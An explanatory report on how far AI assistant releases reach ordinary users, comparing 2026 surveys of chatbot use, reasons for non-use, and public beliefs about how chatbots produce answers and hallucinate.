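# What the public knows about AI assistants, and the gap between release announcements and everyday use

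## AI assistants, their releases and the people who use them

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product that answers questions and carries out requests made in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. A person types or speaks a message, gets a reply within seconds, and can then ask for a shorter version, point out a mistake or change the subject.

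OpenAI said at a press briefing in early December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that relays Bloomberg. The real number of people is probably lower, because someone with two accounts, or with a phone and a work laptop, can be counted twice. OpenAI's own researchers concede this weakness, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* raised it again days later. Still, about one in six counts would have to be duplicates for the total to fall below a billion.

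The product these people open changes every few days. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list twelve updates for November 2026, spread over nine days, and sixteen for September 29 alone. The updates range from new models to a plugin for accountants. Researchers can study how much of this reaches ordinary users and what those users make of the product, but the answers are patchy.

### What is inside an assistant

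A language model produces an assistant's text. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of writing to predict what comes next in a passage, then train it further to give useful replies. When someone sends a message, the assistant's software passes the model the conversation so far, along with instructions the user never sees and sometimes search results or an uploaded file. The model then produces its reply a fragment at a time. This process does not guarantee that the reply is true, and assistants sometimes present false statements as fact. Such statements are usually called hallucinations.

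In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, distinguishes models, the "underlying AI brains", from the apps that people open. The distinction matters because one assistant may run several models of different strength under a single name, so two people who say they tried the same release may have used different models. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. People on the free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription, got GPT-6 Luna a day later. In the previous generation, Luna was the smallest model in the family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

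The default model is the one that answers unless the user picks another. In August 2026, it was the only model that free accounts could select. On some plans, software called a router has at times chosen the model for each message.

ChatGPT's free plan is fairly generous. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, it includes web search, data analysis, picture and file uploads, and image generation. Abilities like these, which go beyond typed conversation, are called features. Since August 2026 the plan has also included unlimited text conversation, though files and images are still limited. Paid plans offer higher limits and stronger models. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* prices Plus at $20 a month and lists among its benefits a wider choice of models and more ways to make them reason. The Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, and many new features appear there first.

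A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it slower and more expensive to run, but markedly better at mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes the Think button that free users received in August 2026, which gives their model more time to work on a hard question. The button is in the message box in a desktop browser, but on a phone the option is inside a menu behind a plus sign, where people who have never heard of it have little reason to look.

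An agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can gather material from a person's files and connected apps and produce a finished report or spreadsheet, or fill in the forms for a passport renewal. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Mollick's guide, which had been all about chat a year earlier, was by July 2026 mostly about systems that do many hours' worth of human work in one go. However, the guide is for people choosing a tool for serious work, and at release OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Work to Free and Go accounts on the web or on phones.

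### From the announcement to the app

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's Health feature before most people could use it. The feature lets people connect their medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT, which can then use them when answering health questions. When OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Health* on January 7, 2026, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. But the company opened only a waitlist, admitted a small group of early users, and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It planned to expand access to everyone on the web and on iPhones "in the coming weeks".

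The technology press reported the news the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described the feature as part of OpenAI's move into specialised products. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) covered the waitlist and the excluded countries for Apple customers. Both headlines used the word "launches", so a person who read only the headline would have thought the product was available, when almost no reader could use it yet.

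Social media posts shorten the message further. When OpenAI introduced Finances, which connects ChatGPT to a user's bank accounts, the product's account on X posted a short notice on May 15, 2026, which the technology news site Thurrott reproduced. The post specified Pro users in the United States but ended with "Your full financial picture, now in ChatGPT", the sort of line people repeat. American users on the free plan got Finances twenty weeks later, on October 2.

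OpenAI had said Health would open in the "coming weeks", but it took twenty-eight weeks. On July 23 OpenAI began opening it to adults in the United States on every consumer plan, on the web and on iPhones, and the technology press covered it again. Android phones followed on November 19. Even then OpenAI warned that the update was arriving gradually and might not be in every account, and it advised people who could not find Health in the sidebar to try another menu. Users in Germany were still waiting ten months after the first headlines.

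A feature can go unused even after it reaches the app. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask what to do with half a cabbage sees Health only as a word in the sidebar and leaves without opening it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access to the early version, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated Health space. The company blamed its design, which required people to move to a separate place to get the full benefit. It changed the feature so that connected records can inform any conversation if the user permits it.

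The 70% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people never used Health. One tester, for example, might have asked ten questions in the usual box and three in the new space. The company had also recruited early users through a waitlist, and people who join a waitlist are presumably keener than the average account holder, so the share would probably be higher among less interested users. Even after the redesign, people still have to connect their records before the assistant can use them in an answer.

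Other releases reach users much faster. OpenAI made the image model described in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) available on every plan the day it was announced. Replacements for something people already use spread faster still. In June 2026, OpenAI replaced, on all plans, the model that turns dictated speech into text, without changing how people dictate. In July it introduced a new voice model, and by November virtually everyone who talked aloud with ChatGPT was using it. This shows how completely a replacement reaches people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, but not how many people do.

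Enthusiasts may learn about a release months before it is announced. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that watches for unreleased AI products, traced the April 2026 image model back to December 2025, when it appeared under code names such as Chestnut and Hazelnut on a public site for comparing models. Features also disappear. OpenAI tested group conversations in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and about a week later opened them to all consumer plans worldwide, as Engadget's *ChatGPT group chats roll out to everyone* reported. In July 2026 it stopped people from starting new ones, so someone who uses ChatGPT twice a month could have missed the feature entirely.

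OpenAI expressly included free accounts in three of its twelve updates of November 2026: a search for live events, the extension of Health to Android, and faster dictation. The first two were available only in the United States. OpenAI did not specify a plan in its notice for a new image model, so the true number may be four. Most of the other updates went to subscribers, and several went to narrow groups such as clinicians or business owners.

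### Hearing of a feature, having it, trying it, using it, understanding it

A sentence like "people now have AI that reads their medical records" can mean at least five things, and arguments about the public and AI often slide from one to another. They are easy to tell apart once spelled out:

- Having heard of a feature means that a person recognises it when someone names or describes it.
- Having access means that it would work in the person's account today, given their plan, country, age and device. They need not know this.
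- Having tried it means at least one use, perhaps out of curiosity.
- Using it regularly means coming back to it for some recurring need. Where "regularly" begins, weekly or monthly, is for each researcher to fix, and results depend on it.
- Understanding it means having a roughly correct mental model, that is, a working idea of how the system gets its results, good enough to foresee when it will help and when it will fail.

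These steps happen in order for some features, but people also skip steps. Dana, an invented example, is a hospital nurse in Ohio with a free account and an Android phone. She uses ChatGPT every day to write emails to her landlord, plan dinners and find plainer wording for a leaflet.

Dana saw a news item about ChatGPT's Health feature in January. She has been able to use it in a web browser since July and on her phone since November, but she has never opened it. She thinks it is a symptom checker and types her own health questions into the ordinary chat box. She made one birthday card with the image tool and has not used it since. Since October, ChatGPT has been able to put small working tools, such as calculators and bill splitters, inside its answers. Dana never heard about that release, but she uses one of these tools most Fridays to split a restaurant bill. Her brother pays for Pro and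 has a "dot", an agent that keeps working on a task between conversations. Dana can't have one on her plan, but he has shown her his, and she can explain accurately that it runs on its own computer in the cloud and that he has to approve a purchase before it pays.

| Feature | Heard of it | Has access | Has tried it | Uses it regularly | Understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
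| Image-making | Yes | Yes | Once | No | Partly |
| Tools inside answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Dots | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

If an interviewer asked Dana whether she uses any of ChatGPT's new features, she would probably say no, but OpenAI's records would list her as a weekly user of one. Her answer and the records would both be accurate, based on the information available to each. If a newspaper counted everyone with access to Health as a beneficiary, the total would include Dana.

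Dana is also a non-specialist, meaning someone who neither builds AI nor follows it professionally, whatever their education or amount of use. She has a nursing degree and uses an assistant every day. She has learned from daily use which requests turn out well, but it gives her no particular reason to know which model she is using, what changed last month or what the $200 plan can do. A colleague who evaluates AI products for the hospital would count as a specialist even if he hardly used ChatGPT at home. The definition also makes a non-specialist of the hobbyist who follows code names for fun, which is a little awkward. Excluding heavy users would be worse, because it would leave out people like Dana, who may still know little about the technology after long experience with it.

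No single kind of evidence covers all five. Surveys can cover hearing, trying and regular use, and some of understanding if the questions are careful, but people can only report what they recognise. Interviews and direct observation get closest to measuring understanding, but only for small numbers of people. In experiments, researchers give every participant access and record what each one manages to do with it.

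A company's usage records are its data on the messages people send, sorted by software into kinds of use. They capture both trying and regular use on a scale no survey can match, but contain almost nothing about what users have heard or understood. The data described in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, so they also leave out accounts that employers manage. Comparisons of use before and after a launch can show whether behaviour changed when access changed. Researchers can mostly establish who has access from the companies' own lists of plans, countries and devices, though a gradual rollout may not have reached a given account on the day of the announcement.

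## Surveys of who uses AI assistants, how often and for what

Surveys are the main evidence on people who never open an assistant, since usage records cover only those who do. Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the first half of 2026, and the share using AI in a given week ranged from 39% to 65%. British figures vary even more. Most of the spread comes from whom the pollsters asked, when they asked and how they worded the questions. The American surveys from early 2026 agree closely on the amount of regular use.

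### How the pollsters found their respondents

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. The respondents belong to a probability-based panel, a standing group recruited by random sampling so that its answers can represent the whole population. Pew picks addresses at random from a Postal Service list, writes to each household and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. It then weights the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily until the sample resembles the country in age, education and other respects, including how often people go online. Adjusting for internet use matters because nearly everyone answers the survey online.

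Pew selects people at random, but its response rate is 3% after accounting for everyone who ignored the invitation, declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for the differences Pew can measure, but if people who are curious about technology are also more likely to join, they will still be somewhat overrepresented.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, works with Ipsos, a polling firm that recruits its panel by address. Ipsos (2026) lists the answers 2,021 adults gave in early March. Another polling firm, SSRS, asks a random panel about AI twice a month. Its *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) compares the February and May results.

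Two other surveys rely on volunteers. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 adult citizens from a panel that people choose to join. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey for the Oxford Internet Institute, covers 2,002 adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Question | Result |
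|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | Volunteers | Ever used an AI chatbot | 93% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Random | "Do you ever use" a chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 3–6, 2026 | 2,021 US adults | Random | Which AI services in the past week | 50% |
| YouGov | April 1–5, 2026 | 1,082 US citizens | Volunteers | How often they use AI tools | 39% at least weekly |
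| SSRS | May 14–18, 2026 | 1,030 US adults | Random | Which AI platforms in the past week | 65% |

The Oxford figure is higher than the others because of its sample. Prolific matched the respondents to the UK population by age, gender and region, but 59% of them had a university degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of people in the UK had ever used a language model and 35% did so weekly. Weekly use in the Oxford sample works out at 68%, almost double the Ipsos figure. The Oxford survey is therefore a better guide to what British users do with assistants than to how many people use them.

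Volunteers don't always push the number up, though. YouGov's weekly figure is the lowest of the American ones.

### Regular use and stray use

Three pollsters, using different wording and two kinds of panel, found that about a third of adults use AI more than once a week. In February, 34% of adults told Pew that they use a chatbot several times a week or more. In YouGov's survey, 32% said the same of AI tools. Among people who had used AI in the past week, 34% told Ipsos they had used it on one day, 49% on two to five days, and 16% on six or seven. These users were half of all adults, so about 33% of adults had used AI on at least two days that week.

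The Ipsos and YouGov surveys differ on how many people use AI less often. One-day users made up 17% of adults in the Ipsos survey, while only 7% of YouGov's respondents described their use as weekly. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Ipsos asked people to tick brand names on a list, and seeing a name helps people remember using it. YouGov asked how often people use "artificial intelligence (AI) tools", so respondents had to decide what counted as one.

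Gemini users are harder to count because Google puts an AI-written summary above many ordinary search results. Someone who reads one while looking up a bus timetable has arguably used Gemini. Epoch AI therefore also asked people who ticked an assistant that is built into other products how they had reached it (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026). Of 264 Gemini users who answered, 47% had seen a summary in search results, 39% had opened Gemini itself, and 32% had used it inside another Google product such as Gmail.

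People could choose more than one route, so the 47% includes some who also typed questions to Gemini. Excluding everyone who might have named another route or been unsure leaves at least 21% of Gemini users who had met it only as a search summary. Gemini users were 21% of adults, so between 4% and 10% of adults had met it only this way. Some of them had also used ChatGPT or another assistant that week and would still count as users, so leaving out Google's summaries would lower Epoch's 50% by at most ten points, and probably by less.

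Also in the same survey, only 75% of past-week users said they had ever typed a question or prompt. Some of the rest may talk to their assistant instead, and others may have overlooked the option in a long list. Still, the past-week users who said they had typed a prompt make up about 38% of adults, close to YouGov's 39%.

Pew asks about AI search summaries separately from chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read these summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

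The surveys also give very different figures for daily use. Pew found that 24% of adults use a chatbot daily, with 8% using one about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. In the Ipsos survey two weeks later, only 8% reported use on six or seven days of the past week. Someone who opens Copilot every working day could reasonably tell Pew "about once a day" but would have to tell Ipsos "2–5 days". People also tend to answer questions about their usual habits by thinking of a typical good week. Ipsos's question leaves less to interpretation, so its figure is safer for strict daily use, while Pew's may be closer to the share of people with a daily habit.

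Most use was brief, regardless of how many days people used AI. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week about the day they used it most. On that day, 62% did one or two quick tasks, 32% used it several times, and 6% relied on it heavily. The heavy users were about 3% of adults.

### Why Epoch found 50% and SSRS 65%

SSRS's figure for May is 15 points above Epoch's for March. But SSRS found only 52% in early February, so the two organizations' results were close when they asked at about the same time. The 13-point rise in SSRS's own figures from February to May is harder to explain.

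Chance could account for some of the rise. The May survey has a margin of error of 3.6 points. If February's is similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 5 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 points.

SSRS also added Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Instagram, to its list of assistants on March 10, and 9% of adults reported using it in that first survey, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). Many of them probably used another assistant too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University survey from the same days in May, found that 41% of adults had used two or more assistants. That leaves 24% who had used just one, and most of those presumably used ChatGPT or Gemini. Adding Meta AI is therefore unlikely to have raised the total by more than a few points.

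ChatGPT and Gemini were on the list both times. Weekly use of ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43%, and of Gemini from 25% to 38%. The Gemini figure is less reliable because, as PPC Land points out, someone who came across it once in a Google search could report having used it. Almost as many Americans reported using Gemini as ChatGPT in a week, but in web traffic figures published in January, ChatGPT had about 65% of worldwide visits to AI sites and Gemini had 22%. The two measures cover different places and months, but they suggest that many people counted as Gemini users use it very little.

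Separate evidence indicates that use did grow. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, in Epoch's own polling with Ipsos. Someone who searches Google every day might reach six days on AI summaries alone, so summaries could inflate this measure too. But a rise of that size in a different panel makes it likely that most of the gap between 50% and 65% reflects ten weeks of growth.

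The Elon survey also found 65%, but it adds little independent support. It ran on the same dates as the SSRS survey, its figures for each assistant are within two points of SSRS's, and its predecessor used SSRS's panel. Rainie and Anderson compare their 65% with 52% in early 2025, but the two figures may measure different things. SSRS's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind* describes the earlier figure as the share of people who "have used" language models, apparently at any time. If so, weekly use in early 2025 was below 52% and has grown faster since then than the comparison implies.

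Other figures are even less comparable. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) describes a late-2025 online poll in which 3,382 of 5,660 people, or 60% before weighting, had used AI in the past week. The difference between that and the 50% of March 2026 may not reflect a real decline, because the earlier poll came from a different firm, which weighted it to represent registered voters. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives a Census Bureau figure of 57% for June 2025, which counts adults who said anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months.

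The October 2026 wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which surveyed 2,015 adults, began a monthly series that should make trends easier to follow. Epoch AI now asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", as it did in earlier waves, and the highest answer is now "5 or more days". That answer includes people who use AI only from Monday to Friday, so comparing it with March's figure for six or seven days would exaggerate the growth in daily use.

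### Who uses assistants, and how that has changed

Chatbot use varies most with age. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 or older. Awareness also varies with age, with 30% of the oldest group having heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5% of the youngest. Among people in upper-income families, 66% use chatbots, compared with 41% in lower-income families. Men and women are now about equally likely to use them, though men were 11 points ahead in 2024. Men are still more likely to use them daily, at 27% compared with 20% of women.

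Gottfried and colleagues put chatbot use at 33% of adults in August 2024 and 49% in February 2026, but the question changed in between from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up should say yes to the old wording and no to the new, so the real growth was probably larger. The figure for ChatGPT alone, which was affected by the same change in wording, rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026.

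AI use has not grown steadily. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use of AI in personal life rose from 15% of adults in April 2025 to 21% in November, but stayed level from August onwards. Sound surveys can therefore suggest conflicting trends, depending on whether they were taken during a lull or after a surge.

Use is much lower worldwide than in the United States. Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, mostly in middle- and high-income countries. Surveys across several rich countries can produce much higher figures. In an October 2025 survey cited by PPC Land, 67% of consumers in North America and Europe used AI more than once a week, about double the share the American surveys found months later. Much of that difference may be due to the survey's volunteer sample.

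### What people use them for

Looking things up is the most common use in every survey. The table gives shares of all US adults. Ipsos asked only past-week users about tasks, so the figures in its column are half the percentages it reported.

| Use | Gottfried and colleagues | Ipsos | YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 42% | 40% | 60% |
| Writing or editing text | Not asked | 30% | 24% |
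| Medical or health advice | 20% | Not asked | 30% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 13% | 35% |
| Technical work or coding | Not asked | 19% | 11% |
| Companionship | 4% | 5% | 14% |

The rows match only loosely. For instance, Ipsos's figure for fun covers "personal reflection or chatting for fun", and its figure for technical work includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming. YouGov's numbers tend to be higher partly because it asked everyone whether they had ever done these things, including people who no longer use AI. That hardly explains why its figure for companionship is about three times as high as in the other two surveys. Volunteers may be unusual in how much they use AI for companionship, or some may tick boxes carelessly.

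In SSRS's May survey, 63% of adults had used an assistant for personal purposes in the past week, compared with 33% for business. Among employed adults in the Ipsos survey who had used AI that week, 20% said it now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 15% said they had taken on tasks they would not have done without it.

YouGov also asked people who had not used AI for a task whether they would consider it. For recipes or cooking advice, 25% had used it and another 34% would consider it. For learning a skill or hobby, the figures were 23% and 39%, and for translation 26% and 38%. A free assistant handles typed requests like these well, so the people who would consider them but haven't tried don't need to wait for a new release. However, 52% would not consider having AI write an email to someone.

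Americans' use of AI for writing is growing slowly. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share who never use it for writing fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of chatbot users are extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, 46% are somewhat confident, and 16% are not too confident or not at all confident. These are self-ratings, so someone who asks only for synonyms may feel entirely confident without knowing what else the assistant does.

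### How many reach the newer features

Ipsos asked people who had used an AI service in the past week which ways of using one they had ever tried. Apart from typing, 48% had asked it to search the web, 42% had made an image, and 41% had uploaded a file or picture for it to analyse. Another 27% had used AI inside another app, such as Copilot in Word. Only 15% had ever had a spoken conversation with AI, so even if everyone who talks aloud to ChatGPT used a new OpenAI voice model, they would be a small minority of users.

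Agents ranked last, with just 9% of past-week users having ever used "an AI system that autonomously completed tasks". Past-week users were half of adults, so that is about 4.5% of all adults. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 7% to 11% of past-week users, or about 3.5% to 5.5% of all adults. This estimate excludes people who had tried an agent but used no AI in the week of the survey, though there can't have been many. When Pew asked in February what kind of AI comes to mind first, 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents.

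These figures predate ChatGPT Work, which came out in July, and near-daily use of AI is rising fast, so the share of users who have used an agent has very likely grown. It is hard to say by how much, because people don't agree on what an agent is. In May, Rainie and Anderson found that 20% of users, and 36% of those under 30, said they had "built their own custom AI agent". Some of them probably meant a chatbot with saved instructions, since 20% is twice the share of users who had ever used an agent ten weeks earlier. The Ipsos question is less open to that reading because it describes what the system does, so the lower figure is the better estimate for March.

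### What people can't report about their own use

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 28% of adults told Pew that they interact with AI several times a day or more. Hardly any of them can have meant chatbots, and they were presumably thinking of recommendations, voice assistants or spam filters. Others with the same phone and apps said they rarely encountered AI. By February 2026 the figure was 36%, but the answers don't show whether people were using AI more or had become more aware of the AI they already used.

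Surveys have trouble measuring the use of features that work without a request. An assistant may search the web without being asked, and the user may not count that as having "had the AI search the web", so the 48% above is probably too low. Users find it even harder to report which version of the assistant they have. In the Ipsos survey, a quarter of users weren't sure whether the service had ever switched them to a less capable one. The surveys did not ask which model people use, and many could not have answered.

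Surveys may also miss some use because people are embarrassed to report it. Of the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they sometimes feel they are cheating when they use a chatbot. Such users may understate how much they rely on one, especially for schoolwork or a job, and most of all when talking to a telephone interviewer.

### Why half of adults stayed away

Pew asked the 51% of adults who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the accuracy of the answers for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29% and a minor one for another 26%. Fear of other people's judgement was a major reason for only 3%.

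A better model would not solve the problem for most of these people. It might ease concerns about accuracy, if people heard about the improvement and believed it, but it would do nothing for someone who sees no use for an assistant. A feature that asks for medical or bank records may put off people who worry about privacy. The 29%, by contrast, might benefit from a simpler product or a little help from a relative. Pew's list did not include cost, so the survey can't show how many people wrongly believe that an assistant costs money.

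Some people may also lack interest in chatbots because they know little about them. In the same survey, 13% of all adults had heard nothing about chatbots. If none of these people use one, they make up about a quarter of non-users, and they can hardly have made a considered decision against it.

Gottfried and colleagues report that few non-users expected to start using a chatbot in the next twelve months: 5% thought they were extremely or very likely to, 16% somewhat likely, and 67% not too likely or not at all likely, while 12% weren't sure. Those at least somewhat likely amount to about 10% of all adults, less than the 13-point rise in weekly use that SSRS found over only three months. Some of that rise must have come from occasional users who became weekly ones. People may also be poor judges of whether they will take up a technology, particularly when it appears in software they already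 use.

### How well known the companies are

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,187 registered voters which of ten listed technology companies they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. For the other five, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 54% of the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 15% of Elon Musk's xAI.

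The researchers, from the California Institute of Technology, also put an invented company called Moros on the list, and 1.8% said they had heard of it. That is too few for careless answers to explain even xAI's 15%. Epoch AI's October list also includes a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removes anyone who selects it. This check does not detect people who tick a real name they only half-recognise.

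Awareness of the companies varied widely between groups. Men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to know Nvidia, and people with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to know Anthropic than those with a high school education or less. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know Anthropic, which had been in the news over a dispute with the Department of Defense. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask how people had heard of each company, so they can't distinguish customers from people who had only read about it in the news.

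AI products are often better known than their makers. SSRS found in May that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 50% had heard of Grok, xAI's assistant. Claude was for a time less well known than its maker, Anthropic. Only 21% of adults knew Claude's name in February, while nearly half of voters recognised Anthropic a month later. By May, after Super Bowl advertising and the Pentagon dispute, the share of adults who knew of Claude had doubled to 42%. Far fewer used it each week, with estimates of 3.0% to 4.4% of adults in three Epoch AI surveys during March and April, and 9% in the SSRS survey in May.

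## Surveys of what people think a chatbot does when it answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is actually doing when it replies to someone. They offered four answers and made the full dataset public. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worked out the results:

| Answer offered | Share of adults |
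|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The pollsters counted the second answer as correct. Regular AI users did no better, with 27% choosing that answer and 44% choosing the database.

The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". Blind guessing among the four answers would produce 25% correct, only slightly below the poll's 28%, but it can't explain why so many people chose the database. If people with no idea had picked evenly, a quarter of them would have chosen the human, so they could make up at most 24% of the sample. Without them, about half of the remaining respondents would still have chosen the database. This check does not detect people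 who ruled out the human and then guessed among the other three answers.

In the same poll, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, while a few thought they mainly play video games, control robots or manage spreadsheets. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

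### How an assistant produces an answer

Knowing more about how a chatbot produces an answer helps in judging these survey responses fairly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the main parts of the process.

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the text is "The capital of Australia is", a half-trained model might put 60% on Sydney and 30% on Canberra. The actual next word is Canberra, so the training software computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of 30%, or about 1.2. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. At 95% on Canberra, the penalty would be only 0.05. After an enormous number of such adjustments, the weights contain a compressed and imperfect record of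 much of what people have written, but no list of questions and answers.

Developers then train the model further on sample requests paired with good replies, and use people's judgements of which replies are better to steer it towards the kind they prefer. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can simply remove its effects to get a neutral model.

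A model's weights don't change during a conversation. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling rule picks a token, and the software adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. A rule that always picks the most likely token produces predictable prose, while rules that sometimes pick less likely tokens produce more variety, so the same question can get two differently worded answers.

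The product around the model can also fetch information. The model may produce a request for a web search instead of the next sentence of a reply. The assistant's software then runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Calculators, programming tools and a user's own files work in much the same way. The model still produces one token after another, but the facts in the reply may now come from a web page the software has just opened.

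This process can also produce sources that don't exist. If someone asks for court rulings on a point of law, a model working without search may write two believable names, then a volume number and a year. Each is a likely continuation of the text before it, but sampling doesn't check whether the case is real. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted citations that an AI had made up this way. Lin notes that courts responded with orders on AI use, some too general to address the specific risk of invented sources.

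### How far the popular answers are wrong

The answer that a chatbot guesses the next words is true of the model but leaves out much of what an assistant does. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT both predicts the next words and looks things up in a database, so a person could defend two of Searchlight's four answers as descriptions of it.

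Ordinary assistants that search the web are in a similar position. Lin cites a test of questions about current facts in which adding search results to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 33% to 49%. The assistant looks something up in these cases, so people who chose the database were less mistaken than the scoring suggests. "The exact answer" is still wrong, because the assistant writes a new passage based on what it found and may misstate the page.

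They may also have been describing their own experience. Most American adults read the AI summaries above search results, which look much like something the search engine found. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, 68% of users said they use language models to find facts quickly, as they would a search engine.

The script is a worse description, though it fits many older customer service bots, which some respondents probably had in mind. Prewritten text occasionally appears in modern assistants too. In the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive subjects. The 23% who thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions were also partly right, since the sample replies used in further training are somewhat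 like that, but they mistook this later and much smaller stage for all of the learning.

A better question would specify whether the assistant had searched the web. Without that detail, the poll can't distinguish people who think every answer already exists somewhere from people who have noticed the links under their answers.

Specialists have simplified ideas of their own. Lin's article is an argument about how people reason, with no count of how many hold each view. It traces six misconceptions through scientific publishing, the media and institutions' guidance as well as the reasoning of ordinary users:

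- Language models are just autocomplete.
- They can only produce the average of the internet.
- They copy out text they have memorised.
- They remember everything a user tells them, or nothing.
- Their further training is a filter that someone could remove.
- They think as humans do, or understand nothing at all.

Several of these answers would lead people to expect too little. Someone who has learned that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" would pass the Searchlight test, but might conclude that it can't solve a new problem or check a figure against a live source. Someone who picked the database might correctly expect it to be able to check a live source.

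### Whether people know that assistants make things up

Searchlight also asked what it means when an AI hallucinates. Of those surveyed, 51% knew it means the AI is making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users answered correctly 49% of the time, compared with 52% for non-users.

That difference could easily be chance. The margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any part of it, so the margin for a difference between two groups is at least 4.5 points. It is safer to conclude that users knew no more than non-users, which is still surprising because users are the ones who receive the false answers. Users who don't check the answers may not notice invented facts, which look just like correct ones. Some people who know about false answers may also avoid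 chatbots because of them. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), three quarters of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as at least a minor reason for not using them.

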